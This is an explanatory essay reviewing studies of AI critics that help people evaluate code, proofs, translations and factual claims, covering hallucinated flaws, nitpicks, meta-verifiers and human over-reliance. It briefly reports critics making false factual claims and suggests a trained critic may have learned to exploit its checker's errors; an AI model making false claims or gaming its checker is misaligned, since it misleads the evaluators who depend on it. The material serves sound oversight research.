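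An experiment with scientific data tables separates invented flaws from trivial ones better than most experiments do. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of 140 clean tables. In at least 48 cases, about a third of all the clean tables, it hallucinated a flaw by making a factual claim that the file contradicts, such as a wrong number of rows or a missing column. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged only four clean tables, each time to ask for fuller descriptions of the columns, which is closer to a nitpick. Models still make false claims, but some make them far more often than others.

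Dong is a single independent researcher, and models made all the judgements that required reading a finding. No human evaluators used the auditors' findings, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms people would have believed.

### Critics that check other critics

Instead of relying on the evaluator to reject false claims, developers can have a second model check them first. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which checks whether the problems reported in a proof are real, is such a model. The critic it helps to train lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is a product of three numbers:

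reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

The format term is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Score accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the critic's score and an expert's. The meta-verifier supplies the last term.

Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A critic that also gives it 0, but blames an arithmetic error that isn't there, has a score accuracy of 1. If the meta-verifier rates the critic's analysis 0, the product of the two numbers is 0, so the critic gets no reward for matching the expert's score.

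Mathematical experts scored the quality of the critic's analyses to provide training data for the meta-verifier. Using the meta-verifier in the critic's training raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the critic's scores. The true improvement may be smaller, because the critic was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier and may have partly learned to exploit its errors.

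The developers then used the two kinds of check to label new proofs. The critic analysed each proof several times, and whenever it reported a problem, the developers used a vote among several further assessments to decide whether it was real. If the votes confirmed enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they confirmed no problems, the proof counted as correct. The developers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

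A second checker could help human evaluators a great deal. In the invented example with 1,000 answers, suppose it discards 80% of the false flags and mistakenly discards 10% of the true ones, leaving 72 true flags and 54 false ones. The less careful evaluators, who accept 90% of true flags and 20% of false ones, would catch about 65 bugs and fault about 11 sound answers. They would make 46 errors in total, compared with 82 without the checker and 68 without a critic at all. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the false flags that get past the checker will tend to be the most convincing ones. If evaluators accepted half of those, they would make about 62 errors, and most of the advantage over working without a critic would be gone.

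A second model can also make the same mistakes as the critic. If both wrongly treat `Cryptodome` as the preferred name, the check only makes a false comment look better supported. Ordinary software is more reliable for the checks it can do. In Dong's experiment with reports of scientific results, a program checked whether each reported number matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports with an inconsistency and no clean ones. But it missed all 25 reports in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The model auditor flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the correct result itself.

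Nobody has established how many layers of checking are worthwhile. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling, a plan in which models help people evaluate the next models, which then help with harder evaluations. They did not know when it would be appropriate to add another step, or whether critiques would work well for that step.

### How companies tune their code reviewers

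Companies that sell AI code reviewers have to choose a balance before the research is settled, and most now stress avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for comments that programmers trust. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

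Suppose, using invented numbers, that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to losing another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At a 20% chance, the average is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. Nitpicks can also do harm, even when they are true. If fixing a matter of style saves 2 minutes, checking the comment takes 3 minutes more than the fix saves. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a nitpick is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

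The right balance between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms depends on the project, so OpenAI lets users adjust it. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A better reviewer can also find more real bugs while raising fewer false alarms, as GPT-5.1-Codex did compared with GPT-5, even when GPT-5 had access to the whole repository.

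*Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, originally used repetition to filter out false alarms. Its reviewer read each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time, and dropped any bug that only one reading had found. A separate model then looked for remaining false positives. If the readings are independent, a real bug with a 50% chance of turning up in each one has a 96% chance of turning up at least twice. With a 10% chance per reading, a false claim gets through only 19% of the time, but so does a subtle real bug. Dong's auditors needed only one reading out of eight to report a bug, which finds more subtle bugs but lets through far more false claims.

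Cursor later replaced the fixed readings with an agent that decides what to investigate. The agent was too cautious, so the company instructed it to flag more. With the first version, according to Kaplan, developers fixed 52% of the reported bugs before merging the change; six months later, they fixed over 70%. Reported bugs per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so unfixed reports stayed at about 0.2 per review while fixed ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The critic itself seems to have improved, rather than just catching more bugs by raising more false alarms.

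Other companies have made similar choices. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that looks for bugs, checks them to remove false positives and ranks them by severity. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* sums up the company's policy as "Silence is better than noise" and reports that its reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment experience improvements* (2026) announced two changes to limit trivial complaints: the reviewer labels comments as high, medium or low severity, and it groups similar comments so that a poor variable name comes up only once. The severity labels would have helped with the "/safedir" critique if the critic had assigned them correctly.

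These companies' measures of success are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but an engineer can ignore a false comment without marking it. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* counts every reported bug that developers left unfixed as a false positive, though a developer may leave a real bug for later. By that standard, 78% of the comments from Cursor's own reviewer were right, compared with 45% for OpenAI's Codex and 31% for Google's Gemini Code Assist. Cursor ran this comparison itself, with a language model as the judge and a different number of code changes for each product.

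None of these figures counts the bugs a reviewer failed to report. A reviewer that commented only when it was certain would score very well on all of them and might still miss most of the serious flaws. Cursor's reviewer now partly addresses this by learning from the comments of human reviewers who spot something it missed. This works only as long as people keep looking for flaws it hasn't pointed out.

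## Where reviewers look and how long they take

An accurate critique can still make a review worse. Each comment takes time to read and check, and it directs the evaluator to one part of the answer, which may leave less attention for the rest. If a critic correctly describes three small flaws in one function, an evaluator who spends the whole session on them may never properly read another function that has a serious bug. Counting hallucinated bugs and nitpicks doesn't measure either effect.

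Reviewers have limited attention even without AI. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that they leave fewer comments on files that appear later in a code review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes an experiment in which Fregnan and colleagues changed the order of the files for 106 practitioners and students, who were more likely to find the bugs in files they inspected first. Since file order affects which bugs reviewers find, a comment that names a particular line probably does too.

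### Three kinds of review, 29 developers

The main experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* measured reviewers' attention and time. Its 29 developers had programmed for 11.4 years on average, and all but three had taken part in code review. The researchers chose six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, prepared each in Java and Python, and planted 48 flaws across the twelve versions. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

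Developers reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

- They worked with no aid.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- They started from a complete review. The researchers had described every planted flaw themselves and had ChatGPT reword the comments, and they told the developers that the review was automatic.

The analysis used 24 reviews per condition, covering the same programs each time. Except where marked, the figures are averages per review:

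| | No aid | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on (all 24 reviews) | 484 | 371 | 407 |
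| Minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews submitted longer lists than unaided developers but found no more of the planted flaws. The reviews already included 42% of those flaws on average, so the developers seem to have found only about one in seven of the flaws that ChatGPT missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Unaided developers found half of all the planted flaws. This comparison is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and the missed flaws may have been harder for people too. But the gap is large, and the researchers concluded that seeing the review first had biased the developers.

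The result is also imprecise because there were so few reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted flaw is almost exactly zero, but a 95% interval would run from about half the odds to about double. The experiment could therefore have missed a useful benefit or a serious harm.

The lines that developers commented on suggest where they looked. Individual developers commented on a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but those who started from the same review tended to comment on the same lines. On the Java version of a program that converts numbers, three unaided developers reported eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. Three developers with ChatGPT's review reported only three such issues. Teams ask several people to review a change partly in the hope that they will notice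 different things, and giving them all the same critique reduces that benefit.

Comments are an indirect measure of attention, since a developer can read a line carefully without commenting on it. Eye tracking would be more direct. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to test whether developers read code differently when a label attributes it to a language model. A similar experiment with critiques could show whether people skip the parts a critique doesn't mention or read them but miss the flaws.

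Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters' agreement was modest, so the gap between the last two averages is only weak evidence of a real difference. One of ChatGPT's low-severity suggestions was to add explanatory comments to code that was already fairly clear. Yet ChatGPT missed a bug that made the number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. The program would turn 255 into 377 instead of FF, so a developer could have caught the bug by trying one number.

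### What a complete review isolates

The comments supplied in the complete review were all true and covered every planted flaw, so any extra time came from reading, understanding and checking them, not from the critic's mistakes. With this review, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when they wrote all the comments themselves.

The differences in total time were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that critiques slow people down, but it gives no sign that they save time. Contractors in OpenAI's main 2022 experiment with summaries didn't save time either.

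Developers whose reviews usually included every planted flaw were hardly more confident than those who had found half, so a manager could not have used these confidence ratings to tell a thorough review from a patchy one. The researchers suggest that confidence comes from understanding the program, which a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer do.

In the third condition, nobody told the developers that the review covered every planted flaw, so they had good reason to keep searching, and they added 5.6 issues of their own. People who had used a reliable critic for months might search less, which would save time but miss some of those additional issues. Every supplied comment was true, so a careful reviewer and one who accepted everything would both have kept them all.

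Today's critics would probably point out far more of the planted flaws than GPT-4 did, which would bring the second condition closer to the third. Reviewers who neglected the rest of the program would then miss fewer flaws on average. The remaining flaws would be ones that a strong critic had missed, and possibly nobody else would be looking for them.

### Review bots at work

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues studied a GPT-4-based review bot at the home appliance company Beko (*Automated Code Review In Practice*, 2024). The company required developers to label what they had done about each comment. Of 1,408 comments, they labelled 73.8% "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or impossible to implement. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the bot to 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards.

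The three projects in the study differed a great deal:

| Project | Closure time before → after | Human comments per pull request before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

The overall average is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many pull requests came from each project. If Project 3's share had grown by ten percentage points and Project 1's had shrunk by the same amount, the average would have risen by about 1 hour 45 minutes even with closure times unchanged within each project. The changes within each project are more informative, but they went in opposite directions. The study had no comparison group, and Cihan and colleagues warn that summer holidays may have affected the results.

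Closure time also includes waiting and repairs. If a pull request stays open longer because its author is fixing a real bug, the critic has succeeded. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites the Beko result as a sign that more comments do not always add value. That may be true, but closure times alone can't establish it. A survey of developers was also inconclusive. Of 22 respondents, ten thought the bot had sped up development and three thought it had slowed it slightly.

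Project 2's pull requests closed in about half the time, which looks like the best result for the bot, but human comments there also fell by nearly four-fifths. The bot may have reported the problems that people used to report, or people may have stopped looking. One survey respondent worried that reviewers would stop looking because they assumed the bot had already mentioned any other problem. Cihan and colleagues did not count the bugs that got through, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

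Human comments also became less frequent in the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* followed. In June 2026, the rate of human comments was 36% of its early-2024 level on changes with traces of AI use and 46% on other changes. The cause is unclear, but a critic's influence on where reviewers look matters more when they have less attention to give.

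Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) report a small trial at the telecoms company Ericsson in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*. They asked nine expert developers to use a review tool for fifteen days. Four agreed that it saved them time, but the study did not measure time independently. Asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, three developers said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas, and four said they sometimes just explained the code. The tool used open models of the Llama 2 generation.

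### Why accepting a comment doesn't show that it was correct

Both the controlled experiment and the Beko study treat acceptance as a sign of quality. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's review, although dividing the averages in the first table gives 81%. The researchers took this to mean that developers considered the comments valid. Even as a claim about developers' opinions, this is uncertain, because a comment stayed in the review unless someone deleted it. At Beko, developers had to deal with open comments before closing a pull request, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have marked suggestions "resolved" without implementing them.

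Acceptance rates don't closely track satisfaction. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique*, developers at Google resolved 40% of the comments from the tool AutoCommenter, but over 80% of their feedback on it was positive.

Even when a comment is correct and the developer sincerely tries to act on it, the flaw may remain. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code then goes through four changes:

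| Change | Accepts −3? | Accepts 0? | Flaw gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone reformats the line | yes | yes | no |
| 2. The author adds a check for negative numbers | no | yes | no |
| 3. The author moves the check to a helper function and corrects it | no | no | yes |
| 4. Someone changes the helper function | no | yes | no |

A measure that counts a comment as resolved once its line has changed would record a success after the first change, even though the program still behaves as before. Someone who tests only the reviewer's example would be satisfied after the second change, but the flaw is gone only after the third.

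Alenezi tested such measures on invented histories of small programs. Of the versions that still contained the flaw, a rule based on changed lines counted 72.9% as fixed. This figure shows how badly the rule can fail on deliberately difficult cases, and Alenezi doesn't present it as an error rate for real projects. A company that wanted to know whether its critic's accepted comments had improved the code would need to test the code.

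### Translations with the errors already marked

People who evaluate machine translations can likewise search for errors themselves or check an AI's list. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) worked with 21 professional translators on English-to-German translations. A GPT-4-based system first marked possible errors and their severity. The translators corrected these marks, then scored each short passage from 0 to 100. The AI had no direct part in choosing the score. The researchers compared this procedure with *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which is the same but without AI marks.

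The AI's marks cut the average time per passage from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. Time per marked error fell much further, from 71 to 31 seconds, but this figure overstates the AI's benefit because leaving a mark in place takes much less time than finding an error. The AI had marked an average of 1.51 errors per passage before the translators began, and their final lists averaged 1.63, compared with 0.45 without AI.

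That threefold increase also depends on who the unaided evaluators are. Riley and colleagues' translators, working from scratch, marked far more errors than the AI systems, although one system used the same GPT-4-based method. A critic therefore seems to help evaluators a great deal if they mark few errors on their own, but much less if they are thorough.

Translators scored more consistently when they saw the AI's marks. The correlation between two people's scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and between one person's scores two months apart from 0.222 to 0.486. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of better evaluations and argue that automation bias can't explain it, because people alone chose the scores. But people who see the same marks may give similar scores whether or not the marks are right. The marks seemed to influence the scores, which averaged 76.7 with AI and 81.8 without.

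The most useful test of whether pre-marked errors make people overlook others used deliberately damaged translations. In one, the researchers replaced the end of a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never". They left the damage unmarked, even where the AI's other marks remained. Translators with AI marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators without it, so the AI's marks did not appear to make them miss more of it.

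Translators without AI scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with only 76% for those with AI. The AI's marks apparently didn't stop translators from noticing the damage, but may have led them to give it less weight in the final score.

The contrast with the programming experiment may come from the length of the material. These passages averaged 18 words, so a translator had to read nearly all of one to check the marks. A developer can check several comments on a 500-line program without reading most of it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the type of error may also matter, since random nonsense is easier to spot than a subtle bug.

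### Highlights without explanations

Highlighting suspicious words without explaining them comes closer to testing attention alone. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, some saw highlights from one of two automatic methods, and some saw near-ideal highlights, which marked the words that most translators in a separate group had changed.

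No kind of highlight made people consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators worked up to twice as slowly on medical texts as they did later without them, but two-thirds worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that medical highlights often led translators to check terminology, while errors of style were quick to fix.

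Translators were two to four times as likely to edit highlighted text as other text. This could mean that the highlights were accurate or that they drew people's edits. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues placed the same highlights over the edits of translators who had never seen them. For Dutch with near-ideal highlights, highlighted text was 4.3 times as likely to be edited as other text when translators could see the highlights, but only 2.6 times as likely when they couldn't. Seeing the highlights therefore seems to explain part of why edits were concentrated there. The ratio didn't drop in this way for Italian, although Italian translators with highlights made more than twice as many edits overall as those without.

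Translators with highlights also fixed 16–20% more of the serious errors the researchers had planted, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Most of them still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called the highlights distracting. Only three people worked in each combination of language and condition, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the near-ideal highlights, like the complete code review, did not consistently save time. A written critique might do better because it explains what is wrong, or worse because it takes longer to read.

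### When to show the critique

One remedy is to have evaluators finish their own review before they see the critic's. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends this, but its experiment didn't test it. We could estimate the possible gain from its results. If a developer found half of the planted flaws alone and then accepted the critic's comments on 42% of the rest, the total would be 50 + 21 = 71%, compared with the 50% that developers reached when they saw ChatGPT's review first. The real gain would be smaller if people and the critic tend to find the same easy flaws.

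This order would not save time, since it adds the work of checking a critique to a full review. The evaluator may also be reluctant to revise a judgement they have already written down. Any improvement might come partly from simply taking a second look, as it did for Riley and colleagues' translators.

Showing comments first can also help. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* also describes, 85 practitioners and students reviewed code with or without seeing existing comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A critic that reports one example of an unusual problem might similarly prompt an evaluator to look for others like it.

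*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* tested a different remedy, letting developers decide when to consult the AI. Ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, each reviewed two pull requests with a tool based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The tool gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they started one review, and only answered their questions during the other. The researchers chose the second mode partly because of the concern that highlighted lines make reviewers overlook other areas.

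Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code, where they valued the overview. Some preferred asking the AI questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. One feared concentrating on the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Interviews and observation alone can't show whether either mode prevented this.

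The same developer suggested a compromise in which the AI first summarises what the code does, the reviewer then looks for problems alone, and the AI lists any others afterwards. This would keep the overview that people valued while delaying the comments that might narrow their search. A summary can still steer attention through what it leaves out, but it doesn't give the reviewer a list of faults.

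Another WirelessCar developer thought the critic would be more useful if the author of the code used it before anyone else reviewed the code. The author could fix the obvious problems, and the reviewer would start with cleaner code and no list to check. The risk, as the Beko respondent described, is that a reviewer who knows a critic has already examined the code may assume there is nothing left to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still calls for controlled and field experiments on automation bias, fatigue and other effects on people who review AI-written code.

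## Whether final verdicts become more accurate

Reviewers who find more flaws do not necessarily reach more accurate verdicts. A critic that only criticises gives evaluators reasons to mark down every answer, good or bad. In the main 2022 experiment, contractors gave lower ratings when they had the critic's help, but this could reflect either better judgement or just greater strictness.

Here is an invented example with two critics and 100 answers, half of them sound and half flawed:

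| | Sound answers accepted (of 50) | Flawed answers accepted (of 50) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a critic | 45 | 30 | 65 |
| With critic A | 35 | 20 | 65 |
| With critic B | 43 | 12 | 81 |

With either critic, evaluators accept 55 answers instead of 75. Critic A makes them stricter but no more accurate, while critic B helps them tell sound answers from flawed ones. Average ratings and counts of reported flaws could be the same for both, so telling the critics apart requires ground truth, an independent record of which answers are flawed.

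RLHF often relies on an evaluator's choice between two answers. If critiques lower the evaluator's opinion of both answers by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. Critiques improve the choice only if they lower the evaluator's opinion of the worse answer more than the better one.

### Comparing summaries in 2022

Before asking contractors to list flaws, Saunders and colleagues had them compare summaries with the help of critiques, which made them faster. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people, as a stand-in for ground truth. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from the model's critiques was small and not statistically significant.

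The result with human-written critiques suggests that good critiques can improve evaluators' verdicts as well as their lists of flaws. The experiment could not distinguish the effect of the model's critiques on verdicts from zero, but they may still have helped.

The majority vote of five unassisted people is also a poor standard for judging an assisted evaluator. If each of the five independently picks the better summary 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. An assisted evaluator who never made a mistake would therefore score only 84%, and an unassisted evaluator with the same 70% accuracy would score 63%. A true gain of 30 percentage points would look like a gain of about 20. The problem is worse if the five tend to miss the same flaws, because an evaluator who learns of such a flaw from the critic and judges correctly would be marked wrong.

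A related test in the same paper had better ground truth but no human evaluators. Contractors had written an honest and a deliberately misleading answer to the same question, so it was clear which one was better. The model critiqued both answers, and the answer whose best critique scored higher for helpfulness counted as the worse one. Sampling more critiques made this method more accurate, but it never did as well as the model's direct estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The helpfulness score's suspected bias towards nitpicks may explain this, since the model can nitpick an honest answer as easily as a misleading one.

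### Choosing the correct program in 2024

McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critics make verdicts more accurate. They used competition-style programming problems, where tests determine whether a solution is correct, and paired a solution that passed with one that failed for each problem. Contractors from the usual pool read a model-written critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. They could not run any code.

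Evaluators' verdicts were slightly more accurate with critiques, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure that OpenAI later added, and it wrote only one critique per solution.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the solutions received far more computation than the critiques. ChatGPT rarely solved problems that were hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to sample many attempts to find one that passed. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts needs about 200 attempts on average to produce a correct solution, while the critic gets one attempt to explain what is wrong with a failed one. The critics couldn't spot the bugs in these programs, and the researchers did little to test whether more computation would have helped.

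The ban on running code probably mattered too, because it made the critics' claims unusually hard to check. In the "/safedir" example, an evaluator could confirm the critic's warning with one trial input. In this experiment, a contractor would have had to trace the code by hand to confirm that a program fails on an empty list, or to dismiss a false claim about the correct program.

Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a better critic could improve it considerably. McAleese and colleagues expect this kind of test to become more informative as models improve.

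### Which parts of an AI's report help

Evaluators can go wrong even when an AI's report gives them relevant information, because the report may also contain a wrong conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied how much of such a report people saw when judging whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The ground truth for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority rating of three trained fact-checkers.

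The AI assistant was a fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It differs from a critic in that it can endorse a sentence, but when it rates one inaccurate and explains why, the result is a critique. Its report had five parts, which one example about strawberries and vitamin C illustrates:

- search results, with short extracts from web pages
- evidence, meaning the most relevant quotations (adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg)
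- reasoning, which applies the evidence to each claim in the sentence
- judgements of each claim and of the whole sentence ("accurate")
- confidence in the overall judgement (95%)

One group of raters worked unaided, eight groups saw different parts of the report, and one group saw two full reports that argued for opposite conclusions. Each group had about 72 people, whom the researchers recruited online without requiring any skill in fact-checking. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right about 60.5% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings for several groups, with words where the paper's text describes a result without giving the percentage:

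| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results only | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Overall judgement only | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Overall judgement and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 (calculated) |
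| Everything | no clear change | 84 | worse |
| Two opposed reports | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

(One figure caption puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the paper's other numbers.)

Raters clearly over-relied on the near-complete report, even though they had read several warnings that it could be misleading. On sentences where the AI was wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements were right only about 45% of the time. They gained almost as much when the AI was right as they lost when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

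Search results with quotations were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still have been useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. A critic could likewise quote a source that seems to contradict an answer and let the evaluator decide whether it does.

The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The comparison with unaided work gave a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with that same baseline. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look this different would be nearly one in five. Showing only evidence also didn't do significantly better than most of the other displays.

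Raters were least accurate with the two opposed reports, though not significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided. They did not over-rely on the reports, but apparently got nothing useful from them either. They had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest display, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored the reports.

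In another set of experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still over-relied on them despite the incentive. Every form of help also made raters slower.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues focused on the least certain sentences because people and the AI had different strengths. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single unaided raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. Letting people overrule the AI everywhere would therefore have lowered accuracy.

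The researchers instead routed each sentence according to the AI's confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted reports and defined confidence as the share of the remaining reports that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 usable reports rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61. People decided the sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, and the AI decided the others.

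On the 280 sentences that went to people, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The additional correct verdicts, about 30 in all, raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a follow-up with 264 people who saw search results and evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

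Some of that last gain may not have come from the evidence. People who had taken part in earlier experiments could join the follow-up, so many raters were probably more practised. In later experiments with the same pool, single unaided raters' accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing now gave 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a meaningful difference. Showing the full report, including confidence, reduced single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

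The evidence for an improvement from routing itself is stronger, since the improvement appeared in both rounds. It depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, which may have made it look slightly larger than it is.

Unaided people are too easy a comparison for an AI aid, because aided people can beat them and still be less accurate than the AI alone. If people reacted to the near-complete report on every sentence as they did on the 280 uncertain ones, they would be right 81% of the time (0.877 × 86 + 0.123 × 45). Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and someone who always copied the AI would be right 87.7% of the time.

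### People who could have copied the AI

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used copying the AI as the standard in two experiments. Both asked two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts knew the right answers, but most participants lacked the background to work them out. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

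In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Half first read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. (The paper names both a GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 model for this experiment.) Participants spent about seven minutes per question and could not consult outside sources.

For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included a suggestion to look up two verbs that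 GPT-4 had translated as "cry" and "scream".

| Percentage of correct answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| People without AI | 55 (before the chat) | 73 (ten people, with online research) |
| People with the AI's answer or a chat | 69 | 74 |
| The same, plus two opposed arguments | 73 | – |
| The same, plus suggested research questions | – | 73 |

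Neither form of extra help significantly improved overall accuracy. In the first experiment, participants overall were 71% accurate, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI. Neither experiment tested a critic that points out flaws in an answer, though the research questions are similar in that they show the evaluator where an answer might be wrong.

Calculations from the first experiment show that participants introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI's original answer was right on 576 occasions and wrong on 192. Participants corrected 72 of the 192 wrong answers, but gave a wrong answer on roughly 100 of the 576 occasions when the AI had been right.

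Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had corrected the AI's mistake. In 20, the chatbot had argued for the right answer after first giving the wrong one. In another 12, participants seemed to have succeeded by accident, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they had noticed the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Participants therefore corrected about a fifth of the AI's 192 errors through their own investigation.

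The two opposed arguments did help on questions where the AI was wrong, and people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer. This finding was exploratory, outside the planned hypothesis tests. It also differs from Jain and colleagues' result, in which opposed reports had no clear effect when the AI was wrong. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could question the chatbot after reading the arguments, which may have kept them more engaged.

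### Why more research made people more confident in wrong answers

Participants in the second experiment became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, including when the answer was wrong. They had time and internet access, and some earned a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. They suggest that people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

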